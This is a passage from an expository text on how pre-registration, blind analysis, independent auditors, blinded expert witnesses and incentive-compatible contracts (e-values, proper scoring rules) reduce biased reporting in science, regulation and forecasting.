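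Researchers register a trial by entering it and its main outcome in a public database before it begins. If the company that published one of its four trials had registered them all, readers would have known that three were missing. But if the entry gives the outcome only as "recovery", the researchers can still report any of the four figures above. An analysis plan removes that choice by stating beforehand how the researchers will treat dropouts, whom they will count and which test they will use.

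Neither advance registration nor independent payment makes a journal publish a disappointing result. With a registered report, the journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist and agrees to publish whatever the study finds, so the authors have less reason to make the study look successful.

Blind analysis helps with decisions that nobody foresaw. Someone hides the result, for example by shuffling the labels of the treatment groups or adding a secret number to the measurements, while the researchers clean the data and choose a method. They then uncover the result and report what that method gives. The researcher with twenty patients would have had to decide about the dropouts without knowing who had recovered. Blinding fails if the researchers can infer the hidden information from the data, as they might from a drug's side effects.

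| Commitment | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Hiding a whole study or switching its main outcome | Most choices in the analysis |
| Analysis plan | Picking the analysis with the best result | Unannounced departures from the plan |
| Registered report | Both of the above, and selection by journals | The choice of question and comparison |
| Blind analysis | Adjusting the method until the answer looks right | Hiding the study afterwards |

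A sponsor can comply with all four and still test its drug against a weak competitor, and someone who invents data can comply with them too.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence for registration comes from 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

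If registration explained the whole difference and the registered trials were unbiased, the earlier trials would have had a bias probability of (0.57 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or 0.53. A favourable report from one of them would then have provided at most 0.9 bits of evidence.

That is probably too harsh, because much else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. Registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so no analysis of it can separate their effects.

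Some rival explanations are less likely. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Unpublished trials are also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

Kaplan and Irvin checked only whether researchers had registered a trial before publishing its results. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Researchers on some of those trials may have registered their main outcome after they already had data.

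Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced the earlier success rate even if the earlier drugs were no better, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers switched.

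Other evidence on medical registration is mixed. The sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials shrank after journals began to require registration. But an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys found no change in how p-values cluster around the usual thresholds when medical journals adopted this requirement.

### Who chooses to be bound?

Results support the hypothesis far less often in registered reports than in standard papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

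If both groups tested equally promising hypotheses and selective publication caused the whole gap, an unfavourable result would be about 3% as likely to appear in a standard paper as a favourable one. Andrews and Kasy's estimate for laboratory economics was 2.9%.

But researchers choose whether to write a registered report. A guarantee of publication is worth most to those who expect a disappointing result, and people often use the format to replicate published findings that they doubt. Registered reports may therefore test less promising hypotheses.

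This self-selection can't easily explain the whole gap. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, studies like our usual one would support only 80% of them. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need almost perfect power and would have to test almost no false hypotheses. We would expect a figure of 44% if about half the hypotheses were true. Self-selection could therefore explain much of the gap between 44% and 80%, but the rest looks like selective reporting, as Scheel and colleagues suspect.

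Researchers can reduce the doubt by comparing each registered report with a similar standard paper, as O'Mahony (2023) set out to do in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. Matching accounts for differences in subject and method, but not for differences in what the authors privately expected to find.

### Registration without a plan

In economics, registration can be studied separately from planning because the American Economic Association's registry lets researchers attach an analysis plan but doesn't require one, and only about half do. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, and had included a plan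 for 44 of those.

Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among results close to the 5% significance threshold, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant (p = 0.45). Within the registered group, however, results from trials with a plan were about 10 points less likely to be significant than those from trials without one. Significant results were 1.4 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when there was a plan, and 2.1 times as likely when there wasn't.

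The gain from having a plan is small. After we apply the earlier correction for selective publication, a published favourable result from our usual study provides 3.6 bits of evidence with a plan and 3.2 bits without one. Randomised trials in top economics journals show little bias to begin with, so a plan might reduce bias more elsewhere.

Even this gain is uncertain. When Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with *unregistered* trials, the advantage near the 5% threshold disappeared. Plans may restrain researchers, or those who register without a plan may be an unusually biased group. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that selection plays some part. They call the comparison between trials with and without plans exploratory because their own analysis plan didn't include it.

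The registry entries help explain why registration alone did so little. About a third of the estimates in registered papers concerned outcomes that the researchers had not registered, and in eight papers none of the main estimates matched a registered outcome. Other entries were so vague that almost any outcome would match. For example, an economist who registers "health outcomes" rather than "incidence of cardiac arrest" can report whichever aspect of health improved.

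Authors also leave out parts of their experiments. Franco and others, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, studied survey experiments whose full questionnaires were on record. About 40% of the resulting papers omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one outcome.

Departures from a plan are often sensible, since patients drop out and better methods appear. If the author says which results were planned, a reader can count those at full value and treat the others as the best of an unknown number of results. Many psychology journals expect authors to say which results were planned, but economics has no such custom. When a paper doesn't say, the reader has to compare it with the registry or discount everything in it.

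### Opponents who agree on a test

Registering a plan in advance doesn't stop a researcher from designing a test that a favourite theory is bound to pass. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design the experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. Each side then has a reason to object to a test that favours the other.

Neuroscientists have tried this with two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, advocated by Stanislas Dehaene, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form an integrated whole. Supporters of each had gathered evidence for years without testing the theories against each other.

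*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the joint test. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on criteria for passing and failing. The team then used scanners and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

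According to the summary in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither prediction was fully confirmed. Insensitive instruments are unlikely to explain the missing burst at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, because the same sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and other areas responded when it disappeared.

The consortium declined to name a winner. Supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data, and supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes had covered too few sites to detect the synchrony. Both sides had agreed on the test, but neither had committed to changing its mind if the result went against it.

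One reason is that the two sides agreed on what would count as a failure but not on how much a failure should matter. Suppose they had declared in advance that the burst was 90% likely under workspace theory and 20% likely under the rival theory. Its absence would then have had a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 3 bits against workspace theory. If workspace theory's supporters could decide afterwards that the burst had been only 50% likely under their theory, the loss would shrink to 0.7 bits. Ferrante and colleagues see a need for a quantitative framework for testing theories. Such a framework would also have to handle cases in which both theories fail, because their failures may cancel in the ratio between them while a third theory gains on both.

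The collaboration took seven years from a 2018 meeting in Seattle to publication, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the project's own history. The team registered a fourth version of its plan after seeing early results, which would normally defeat the purpose of registering one. But it had divided the data, using one part to refine the methods and keeping another to check the results. It later released the full data set, so outsiders can test either side's explanations for failed predictions.

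*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, with a team that again includes supporters of each.

### Auditors the factory can't choose

Advance commitments work less well when the reporter's income depends on pleasing a client. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors usually charged about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some didn't take them.

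Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. For two years, a random half operated under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
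- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors had put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an invented reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The engineers found 19% in that range.

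The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If a reading within the limit counts as favourable, the figures for all pollutants combined give a direct estimate of u, because the engineers' readings show what an honest report would have been.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
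| Implied bias probability (u) | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Most that a report of compliance can be worth | 0.6 bits | 2.8 bits |

Under the old rules, an auditor's report that a factory was within the limit gave the regulator almost no information. The new rules made the same report strong enough evidence to raise even odds of compliance to about 7 to 1.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest people signing up for the new system. This is encouraging, given that a flat fee failed to remove bias in the laboratory experiments. The agents in those experiments still had a client to represent, whereas the Gujarat auditors no longer owed their job to the factory and knew that somebody might check their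 work.

The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, since a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

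Duflo and colleagues tested the rules together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though no randomized comparison supports this. The researchers argue that the rules work only in combination. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who must please the factory to be rehired has reason to risk being caught.

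### What independence costs, and who pays

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost roughly $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The checks were cheap because an engineer can repeat a pollution reading in a day. Repeating a large drug trial may take years and cost as much as the original, so a regulator couldn't back-check a fifth of such trials.

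The party with the stake can still pay, as long as it can't choose whom it pays or make payment depend on the answer. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives officials no say in who audits whom. Factories pay a fixed fee. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system will also need a pooled fund, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. The Gujarat experiment supports that advice, but it can't show how well random assignment would work without the fund.

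Random assignment also wastes what auditors learn about a client. An auditor may need months to understand a bank's accounts, so a new one every year would spend much of the time learning them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A longer assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client, but the client still can't offer renewal as a reward. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who check the auditors might begin to collude with them.

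### Experts who don't know who hired them

Most American states have long forbidden paying expert witnesses a fee that depends on the verdict, and English courts strongly discourage it. An expert promised $50,000 for a win would earn an expected $500 for every percentage point that exaggeration added to the client's chance of winning. The jury would then have little reason to treat the expert's opinion as evidence, since almost any expert paid this way would give an opinion that helped the client.

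The ban on paying experts only if their side wins disadvantages people who can't afford to pay an expert in advance. Their lawyer can often work on those terms, but their expert can't, so a wealthy opponent may be the only side with expert evidence. The ban also leaves most of the stake in place. A lawyer can still hire an expert already known to be sympathetic, and the expert still hopes for more work. The forensic experts who shifted their scores towards the side they thought had hired them were all paid the same flat fee.

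The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed that lawyers request expert opinions through an intermediary, who would choose a qualified expert and send the file without revealing which side had asked. The lawyer would then see the opinion and decide whether to use it. An expert who testified could tell the jury that they had reached their opinion before learning whom it would help.

This removes the expert's loyalty to a side and the lawyer's choice of a sympathetic expert. It doesn't exclude experts because of their past clients, so it loses less expertise than a ban on conflicted witnesses would. But the expert mustn't be able to guess the side from the file or the wording of the questions. The court also needs a record of the original opinion, because the expert will know the side by the trial and may shift their opinion towards it.

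The lawyer's right to discard an opinion would also let a rich client buy five blind opinions and show the jury only the best. That opinion would be weaker evidence than it looked, like one successful trial that a sponsor picks from five. The intermediary would therefore have to tell the court how many opinions each side had requested. Each side would still pay for its own experts, and would also risk paying for an opinion it couldn't use. A company with many cases can bear that risk more easily than a person with one.

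## Can rewards be designed so that bluffing does not pay?

A drug company bluffs when it runs a trial of a drug it knows is useless, hoping for a lucky result. The company knows which drug is its own, so a regulator can't remove its stake the way a court can by hiding from an expert which side is paying. The regulator can instead set the rewards so that testing a drug is profitable, on average, only if the drug works.

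### When a useless drug is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with our usual study (α = 0.05, power 0.8). The trial costs $10 million. The company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect a return of 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million from a trial that costs $10 million. It would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million and the average profit is $40 million, so companies with useless drugs have a reason to apply. If there are 20 useless drugs for each effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

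Approval has a likelihood ratio of 16, or 4 bits, in both cases. The larger reward changes the prior odds, because it changes which drugs companies submit. A reader with an unbiased report and the correct likelihood ratio can therefore still be misled by using prior odds from when the reward was smaller.

Let C be the cost of the trial and R the reward for approval. A company with a useless drug receives R with probability α, so its expected profit is αR − C, which is positive when α exceeds C/R. To prevent this, α should not exceed C/R, a rule the economist Tetenov derived in 2016. For the $1 billion drug, the limit is 1%. At α = 0.005, a company with a useless drug would again lose $5 million on average.

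The rule still works if a company can hide its failed trials, provided it pays for each one. At α = 0.005, a useless drug needs 200 trials on average to get one success, which would cost $2 billion to win $1 billion. The rule does not protect against biased analysis in this way, because biasing an analysis costs almost nothing. If bias turns a would-be failure into a success with probability u, a useless drug succeeds with probability α + u(1 − α), which must stay below C/R. For the $1 billion drug, any u above 1% makes bluffing profitable, however small the regulator makes α.

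Bates and colleagues applied the calculation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA staff have a good deal of discretion, so the paper uses three simplified rules for approval. The table shows what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo if the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
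|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with p < 0.01 | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The first rule deters bluffing for all but the rarest blockbuster drugs. The third is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one non-significant one. Tetenov had concluded that even an α as high as 15% would deter bluffing for an average drug. The two results are compatible, because Bates and colleagues deliberately studied the cheap trials and very profitable drugs that a bluffer would choose.

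### Companies that aren't sure

Companies seldom know for certain that a drug is useless. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) show that the decision to run a trial still tells the regulator something about the company's private opinion. A company that expects at least to break even must put its chance of approval at C/R or more. The chance that its drug is useless and gets approved anyway is at most α. Dividing the second figure by the first gives:

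share of approved drugs that are useless ≤ αR/C

At Tetenov's limit of α = C/R, this bound is 100%. The limit deters companies from testing drugs they know don't work, but it gives no guarantee about drugs with a small chance of working, and there are many of those. By one estimate, companies abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for each one that reaches a phase III trial. Bates and colleagues suggest setting α at about a quarter of C/R, which keeps the share of approved drugs that are useless to 25% or less. They accept a share that high because rejecting an effective drug typically does more harm than approving a useless one. For the $1 billion drug with a $10 million trial, α would be 0.0025.

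The regulator doesn't need its own prior, because it can infer enough about the company's prior from the company's willingness to pay. The company's beliefs don't have to be correct. The same bound applies to any group of companies whose trials together don't lose money in expectation.

The analysis so far assumes that companies care only about average profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) allows for companies that dislike risk. Suppose a company has $20 million and values money logarithmically, so that halving its wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. It would run a $10 million trial with a $100 million reward only if the chance of approval were at least 29%, whereas a risk-neutral company would need only 10%. A threshold that deters risk-neutral bluffers therefore deters risk-averse ones too.

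Shi and colleagues estimate the effect of risk aversion for a drug that is worth $25 billion if it works and $800 million if it doesn't, with trials costing $200 million. If the FDA required one trial with p < 0.01, at most 39% of approved drugs would be useless if companies were risk-neutral, and at most 23% if they were highly risk-averse. But a regulator who overlooks companies' risk aversion may set a threshold so strict that even those with good drugs don't apply.

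This analysis does not account for companies that risk other people's money. If a company would go bankrupt after losing $4 million, its creditors bear the rest of the $10 million, so the C in Tetenov's rule should be $4 million.

### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Approval is an all-or-nothing reward. Bates and colleagues' first paper instead proposes a licence that caps the profit a company may make from its drug, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. The company and the regulator agree on the formula for the cap before the trial.

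The formulas that deter bluffing turn out to be a familiar statistical object. An e-value, as Ramdas and Wang (2025) define it in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, is a measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages no more than one if the null hypothesis is true. Let L be the cap, which can't be negative, and let E₀ stand for the average over possible trial results if the drug is useless. A company that knows its drug is useless, and can earn the full cap, expects a profit of:

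E₀[L] − C = C × (E₀[L/C] − 1)

Since the cost C is positive, the expected profit from a useless drug is zero or less exactly when the reward divided by the cost, L/C, averages at most one. This is the definition of an e-value, so a reward schedule deters people who know their drug is useless if and only if L/C is an e-value. Ordinary approval is a special case in which a useless drug earns R with probability α and nothing otherwise. The average of L/C is then αR/C, and requiring this to be at most one gives Tetenov's rule.

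The likelihood ratio for the coin that gave HHHHHT is also an e-value. Suppose a company pays C to toss its coin six times and receives C times the likelihood ratio for a 5/6 chance of heads over a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the company gets C back on average. If the coin lands heads 5/6 of the time, each toss multiplies the average reward by (5/6)(5/3) + (1/6)(1/3), or about 1.44, so the company gets back about 9C on average after six tosses.

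Bates and colleagues would let the company choose any e-value it likes before the trial. If the company could never sell more than R worth of the drug, its best choice is a licence to sell the full R whenever the likelihood ratio passes a threshold set so that α = C/R. The company picks Tetenov's limit for itself, so the regulator doesn't need to know R. A company that expects only $50 million from a $10 million trial would choose an α of 20%. The usual 5% would also deter it from bluffing, but would reject effective drugs more often than necessary.

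The cap need not disadvantage a good drug much, because likelihood ratios grow exponentially with the size of the trial. If the drug's effect is 0.2 standard deviations, the typical likelihood ratio passes 100 after about 230 patients.

### Why paying the likelihood ratio rewards exaggeration

Besides keeping out useless drugs, the regulator may also want to know how well a drug works. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) asks whether a contract can make companies state the size of the effect honestly.

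Suppose the trial produces a result x that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on the true effect μ. Before the trial, the company claims an effect of m. The likelihood ratio for the claim over no effect is exp(mx/σ² − m²/(2σ²)), and if the company receives C times this ratio, known failures can't profit. But Ramdas shows that the ratio's average is:

exp(mμ/σ²)

This keeps rising with m. Any company whose product works at all does best to claim the largest effect that the contract allows.

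Paying the log-likelihood ratio instead removes this incentive. The average payment, in natural logarithms, is then mμ/σ² − m²/(2σ²), which is highest when m = μ. The table compares the two payments for a true effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Claimed effect (m) | Average likelihood ratio | Chance that the ratio exceeds 1 | Average log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 65% | 0.14 bits |
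| 0.5 (the truth) | 1.28 | 60% | 0.18 bits |
| 1 | 1.65 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2.72 | 31% | −1.44 bits |
| 4 | 7.39 | 7% | −8.66 bits |

If rewards are proportional to the likelihood ratio, a company that claims an effect of 4 will usually get almost nothing, but occasionally the ratio is enormous, and those wins dominate the average. Taking the logarithm shrinks the wins and turns a ratio close to zero into a heavy loss. So a shared record that rewards its contributors should pay them in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, not the ratio itself.

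The log-likelihood ratio works as a reward because it is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. It equals the logarithm of the probability density that the claim gave to the result, minus the logarithm of the density under no effect. The company's claim can't change the second term, so the company earns more when its claim gave the result a higher density.

In general, a scoring rule pays S(q, x) to someone who states the probabilities q and then sees the outcome x. It is proper if a reporter who believes p can never expect more from stating another q, and strictly proper if every other q has a lower expected payment. Under the logarithmic rule, a reporter who states q instead of p expects to lose:

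Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)]

This loss is never negative. The natural logarithm of q/p is at most q/p − 1, and the average of q/p − 1 under p is at most zero because the probabilities in q add up to at most one. The loss is zero only if q and p are the same.

However, an honest reporter can end up owing money. In the example, a company that truthfully claims 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood ratio in 40% of trials, and a result of −1.5 would leave it owing 1.26 bits. Paying the company an upfront fee would reduce such losses, but no fee could cover them all, because results on a bell curve have no lower limit. A fee larger than the cost of the trial would also attract companies that know their treatment doesn't work, since they could keep nearly all of the fee by claiming a tiny effect.

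### Contracts that reward honest claims

Ramdas looks for contracts that never charge the company more than the cost of the trial, deter known failures and still make honesty the best policy. One of them compares how close the result falls to the claim with how close it falls to zero:

reward = C × {1 + η[K(x − m) − K(x)]}, where K(z) = exp(−z²/(2a))

K is a bell-shaped curve that is highest when z is zero. The regulator chooses the curve's width a and a number η between 0 and 1 that sets how much money is at risk. If the product is useless or harmful, its results centre on zero or below, closer to zero than to any positive claim, so the company loses on average. If the product works, its results are most likely to fall near the true effect, so the company does best by claiming that effect. This is true for every σ, so the company doesn't need to know how noisy its results will be.

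With a = 1, η = 0.9 and the same true effect of 0.5, an honest company makes an average profit of 3.9% of the trial's cost. A company that claims an effect of 1 breaks even, and one that claims 2 loses 24%. The honest profit is small because the reward always lies between 0.1 and 1.9 times the cost. Ramdas therefore mixes in a second payment that grows as positive results accumulate. Ten positive observations in a row multiply the money in this second part by 186. This payment doesn't depend on the claim, so it leaves the incentive for honesty intact.

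The noise matters because a plain likelihood ratio is an e-value only if the standard deviation, σ, is right. Suppose the contract uses whatever σ the company states. A company with a useless product and a true σ of 1 could claim an effect of 1 and a σ of 0.8. Under Ramdas's formula, it would receive 1.55 times its costs on average. Understating the noise makes ordinary chance results look like rare events, and the company profits from the favorable ones.

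Every contract needs some assumption about the data. Two products may be identical except that the first has a positive average effect, while the second carries a very rare risk of a disaster bad enough to bring its average down to zero. In a trial of any fixed size, the two will almost always produce the same kind of data. The contract mustn't let the maker of the second product profit, so it can't guarantee a profit to the maker of the first. Ramdas proves this for any product whose results could be arbitrarily bad. If the regulator knows a lower limit for the results, honest contracts become possible.

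### Companies that stop when they like

Companies may also watch the data come in and decide when to stop. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to this case. If the company receives its reward at the end, it can't expect to profit from a known failure as long as the reward divided by the cost is an e-value under every stopping rule. The running likelihood ratio for a hypothesis fixed in advance meets this condition, for the same reason that no stopping rule helps a gambler in a fair game.

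Paying a company while evidence is still coming in is harder, because a regulator that has let the company sell its drug can't take the profits back if later data look worse. Chugg and colleagues suggest paying a fixed sum the first time the evidence reaches each of several milestones. The probability that a useless drug ever reaches a likelihood ratio of k is at most 1/k, so for such a drug, the payment at that milestone costs the regulator on average at most 1/k of the fixed sum.

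For a $10 million trial, the regulator could offer $16 million at a ratio of 2, $4 million at 4 and $8 million at 8. The average payout to a useless drug is then at most 16/2 + 4/4 + 8/8 = $10 million, the cost of the trial. Paying $2 million, $4 million and $64 million at those ratios would keep the same limit and give the company more reason to gather strong evidence.

These contracts deter bluffing but don't guarantee honest claims. Chugg and colleagues simulated a product that succeeds 70% of the time. The null hypothesis was that it succeeds at most 50% of the time. If waiting for one more observation reduced the value of future payments by 0.5%, a company that bet according to the true 70% earned at least 98% of the best possible return. If waiting reduced it by 10%, the best fixed bet was equivalent to claiming a success rate of about 84%. Impatient companies gain from exaggerating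 because larger bets can reach the milestones sooner.

### What the regulator has to know

All these results assume that the data are real. Ramdas writes that "strategic data manipulation is arguably impossible to handle", and a company that can invent results will collect the highest reward on offer. Such a contract would therefore need a check like the surprise readings used on Gujarat's auditors.

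The regulator must also know what the trial cost. If a company says it spent $50 million but spent only $25 million, a licence based on the stated figure will earn the company, on average, twice what it spent on the trial when the drug is useless. Even honest estimates vary widely, from a median of $20 million to a mean of $291 million for late-stage trials in the studies that Bates and colleagues cite.

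Profit licences would be a large change for the FDA, which doesn't cap drug companies' prices or profits. The FDA could apply Tetenov's rule without licences by demanding stronger evidence for drugs with larger markets, but it would then have to estimate R itself. The simple calculations probably overstate the temptation to bluff, since they leave out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug. But they also leave out rewards that don't depend on the result, such as a rise in the company's share price when it announces a trial. If such a reward exceeds the cost of the trial, the company gains by testing a useless drug even if the regulator is certain to reject it.

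## What happens when forecasters have a stake in the event or the decision?

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy only if the forecaster gains nothing else from the forecast. An analyst who owns shares in a drug company may profit when the published odds of approval go up, whatever the drug's real chances. The analyst then does best by reporting somewhat higher odds than they believe, accepting a lower expected score in exchange for a likely gain on the shares.

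### How far a small stake moves a forecast

Suppose a client pays the analyst by the quadratic score, k[1 − (r − x)²]. Here r is the reported probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the amount of money that depends on accuracy. An analyst who believes the probability is p loses k(r − p)² on average by reporting r instead. If the shares bring a benefit of b per unit of reported probability, the exaggeration also gains b(r − p). The gain minus the loss is largest when:

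r = p + b/(2k)

With k = 1 and b = 0.2, the analyst adds 0.1 to every forecast. A belief of 0.60 becomes a report of 0.70, which adds 0.6 bits of spurious evidence. A belief of 0.85 becomes a report of 0.95, which adds 1.7 bits. An analyst who believes 0.90 or more reports certainty.

Even a tiny stake gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate a little, because the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration while the loss grows with its square. A small enough exaggeration therefore gains the forecaster more than it loses. To keep the exaggeration down to one percentage point, the client would have to make k fifty times as large as b.

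A logarithmic score distorts a record kept in bits less than the quadratic score above. With natural logarithms and a weight of 0.5, it penalizes small errors near 50% as heavily as the quadratic score does. The forecaster's best report r then exceeds their actual probability p by 0.4 × r(1 − r), so the exaggeration shrinks as the report approaches certainty.

| Belief | Report under the quadratic score | Spurious evidence | Report under the logarithmic score | Spurious evidence |
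|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.6 bits | 0.60 | 0.6 bits |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.6 bits | 0.69 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.7 bits | 0.89 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | unlimited | 0.93 | 0.5 bits |

For this stake, the spurious evidence under the logarithmic score stays below 0.74 bits no matter what the analyst believes. A reader who knew b and k could remove all of it, but readers rarely know what a forecaster stands to gain.

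### Cancelling the stake

Forecasters often care about a decision that depends on their forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more, the quadratic score has a weight of 1, and the kickback is worth 0.04. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% loses 0.01 in expected score by saying 50%, but gains 0.04 from the kickback. The forecaster gains by lying for any belief between 30% and 50%, so the forecasts are wrong when the mayor's decision is close. Below 30%, the lost score exceeds the kickback, and above 50%, an honest forecast already gets the hall rented.

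Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor deducts 0.04 from the fee whenever the ceremony goes to the hall, which cancels the kickback and makes the forecaster's total income a proper score again. The mayor could instead add 0.04 whenever the ceremony stays in the park, which costs more but may be necessary if the forecaster would otherwise refuse the job. Boutilier shows that a payment rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best choice only if the payment and the private benefit add up to a proper score.

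The mayor needs to know the size of the kickback, though the forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance. If the kickback is 0.05 and the mayor deducts only 0.04, the remaining 0.01 still gives forecasters a reason to misreport when their belief is within 10 points of the threshold. Boutilier suggests narrowing that range with a score that penalises errors more heavily near the threshold. Asking the forecaster about the kickback won't help much, because a forecaster has reason to understate a benefit that the mayor will deduct and to overstate a loss that the mayor will compensate.

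Large stakes are also expensive to cancel. If a company stands to gain $1 billion from a drug's approval, a regulator who wanted an honest forecast from the company would have to take $1 billion from it if the drug is approved or pay it $1 billion if the drug is rejected.

### Many experts with unknown stakes

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) ask how well a decision-maker can do without knowing each expert's stake. In their example, a city consults experts on the chance of an extreme storm before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers.

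Suppose a city spends $1 million for each percentage point of the average forecast. Ten experts share a budget of $1 million for accuracy, so k is $100,000 for each. Each expert also secretly earns a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. Moving one forecast from 0 to 100% raises the city's spending by $10 million, so b, the expert's extra income, is $10,000. Each expert therefore exaggerates by b/(2k), or five percentage points. The city overspends by $5 million, and each expert earns only $5,000 from it.

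In general, the overspending is proportional to:

(total stakes / budget) × (slope² / number of experts)

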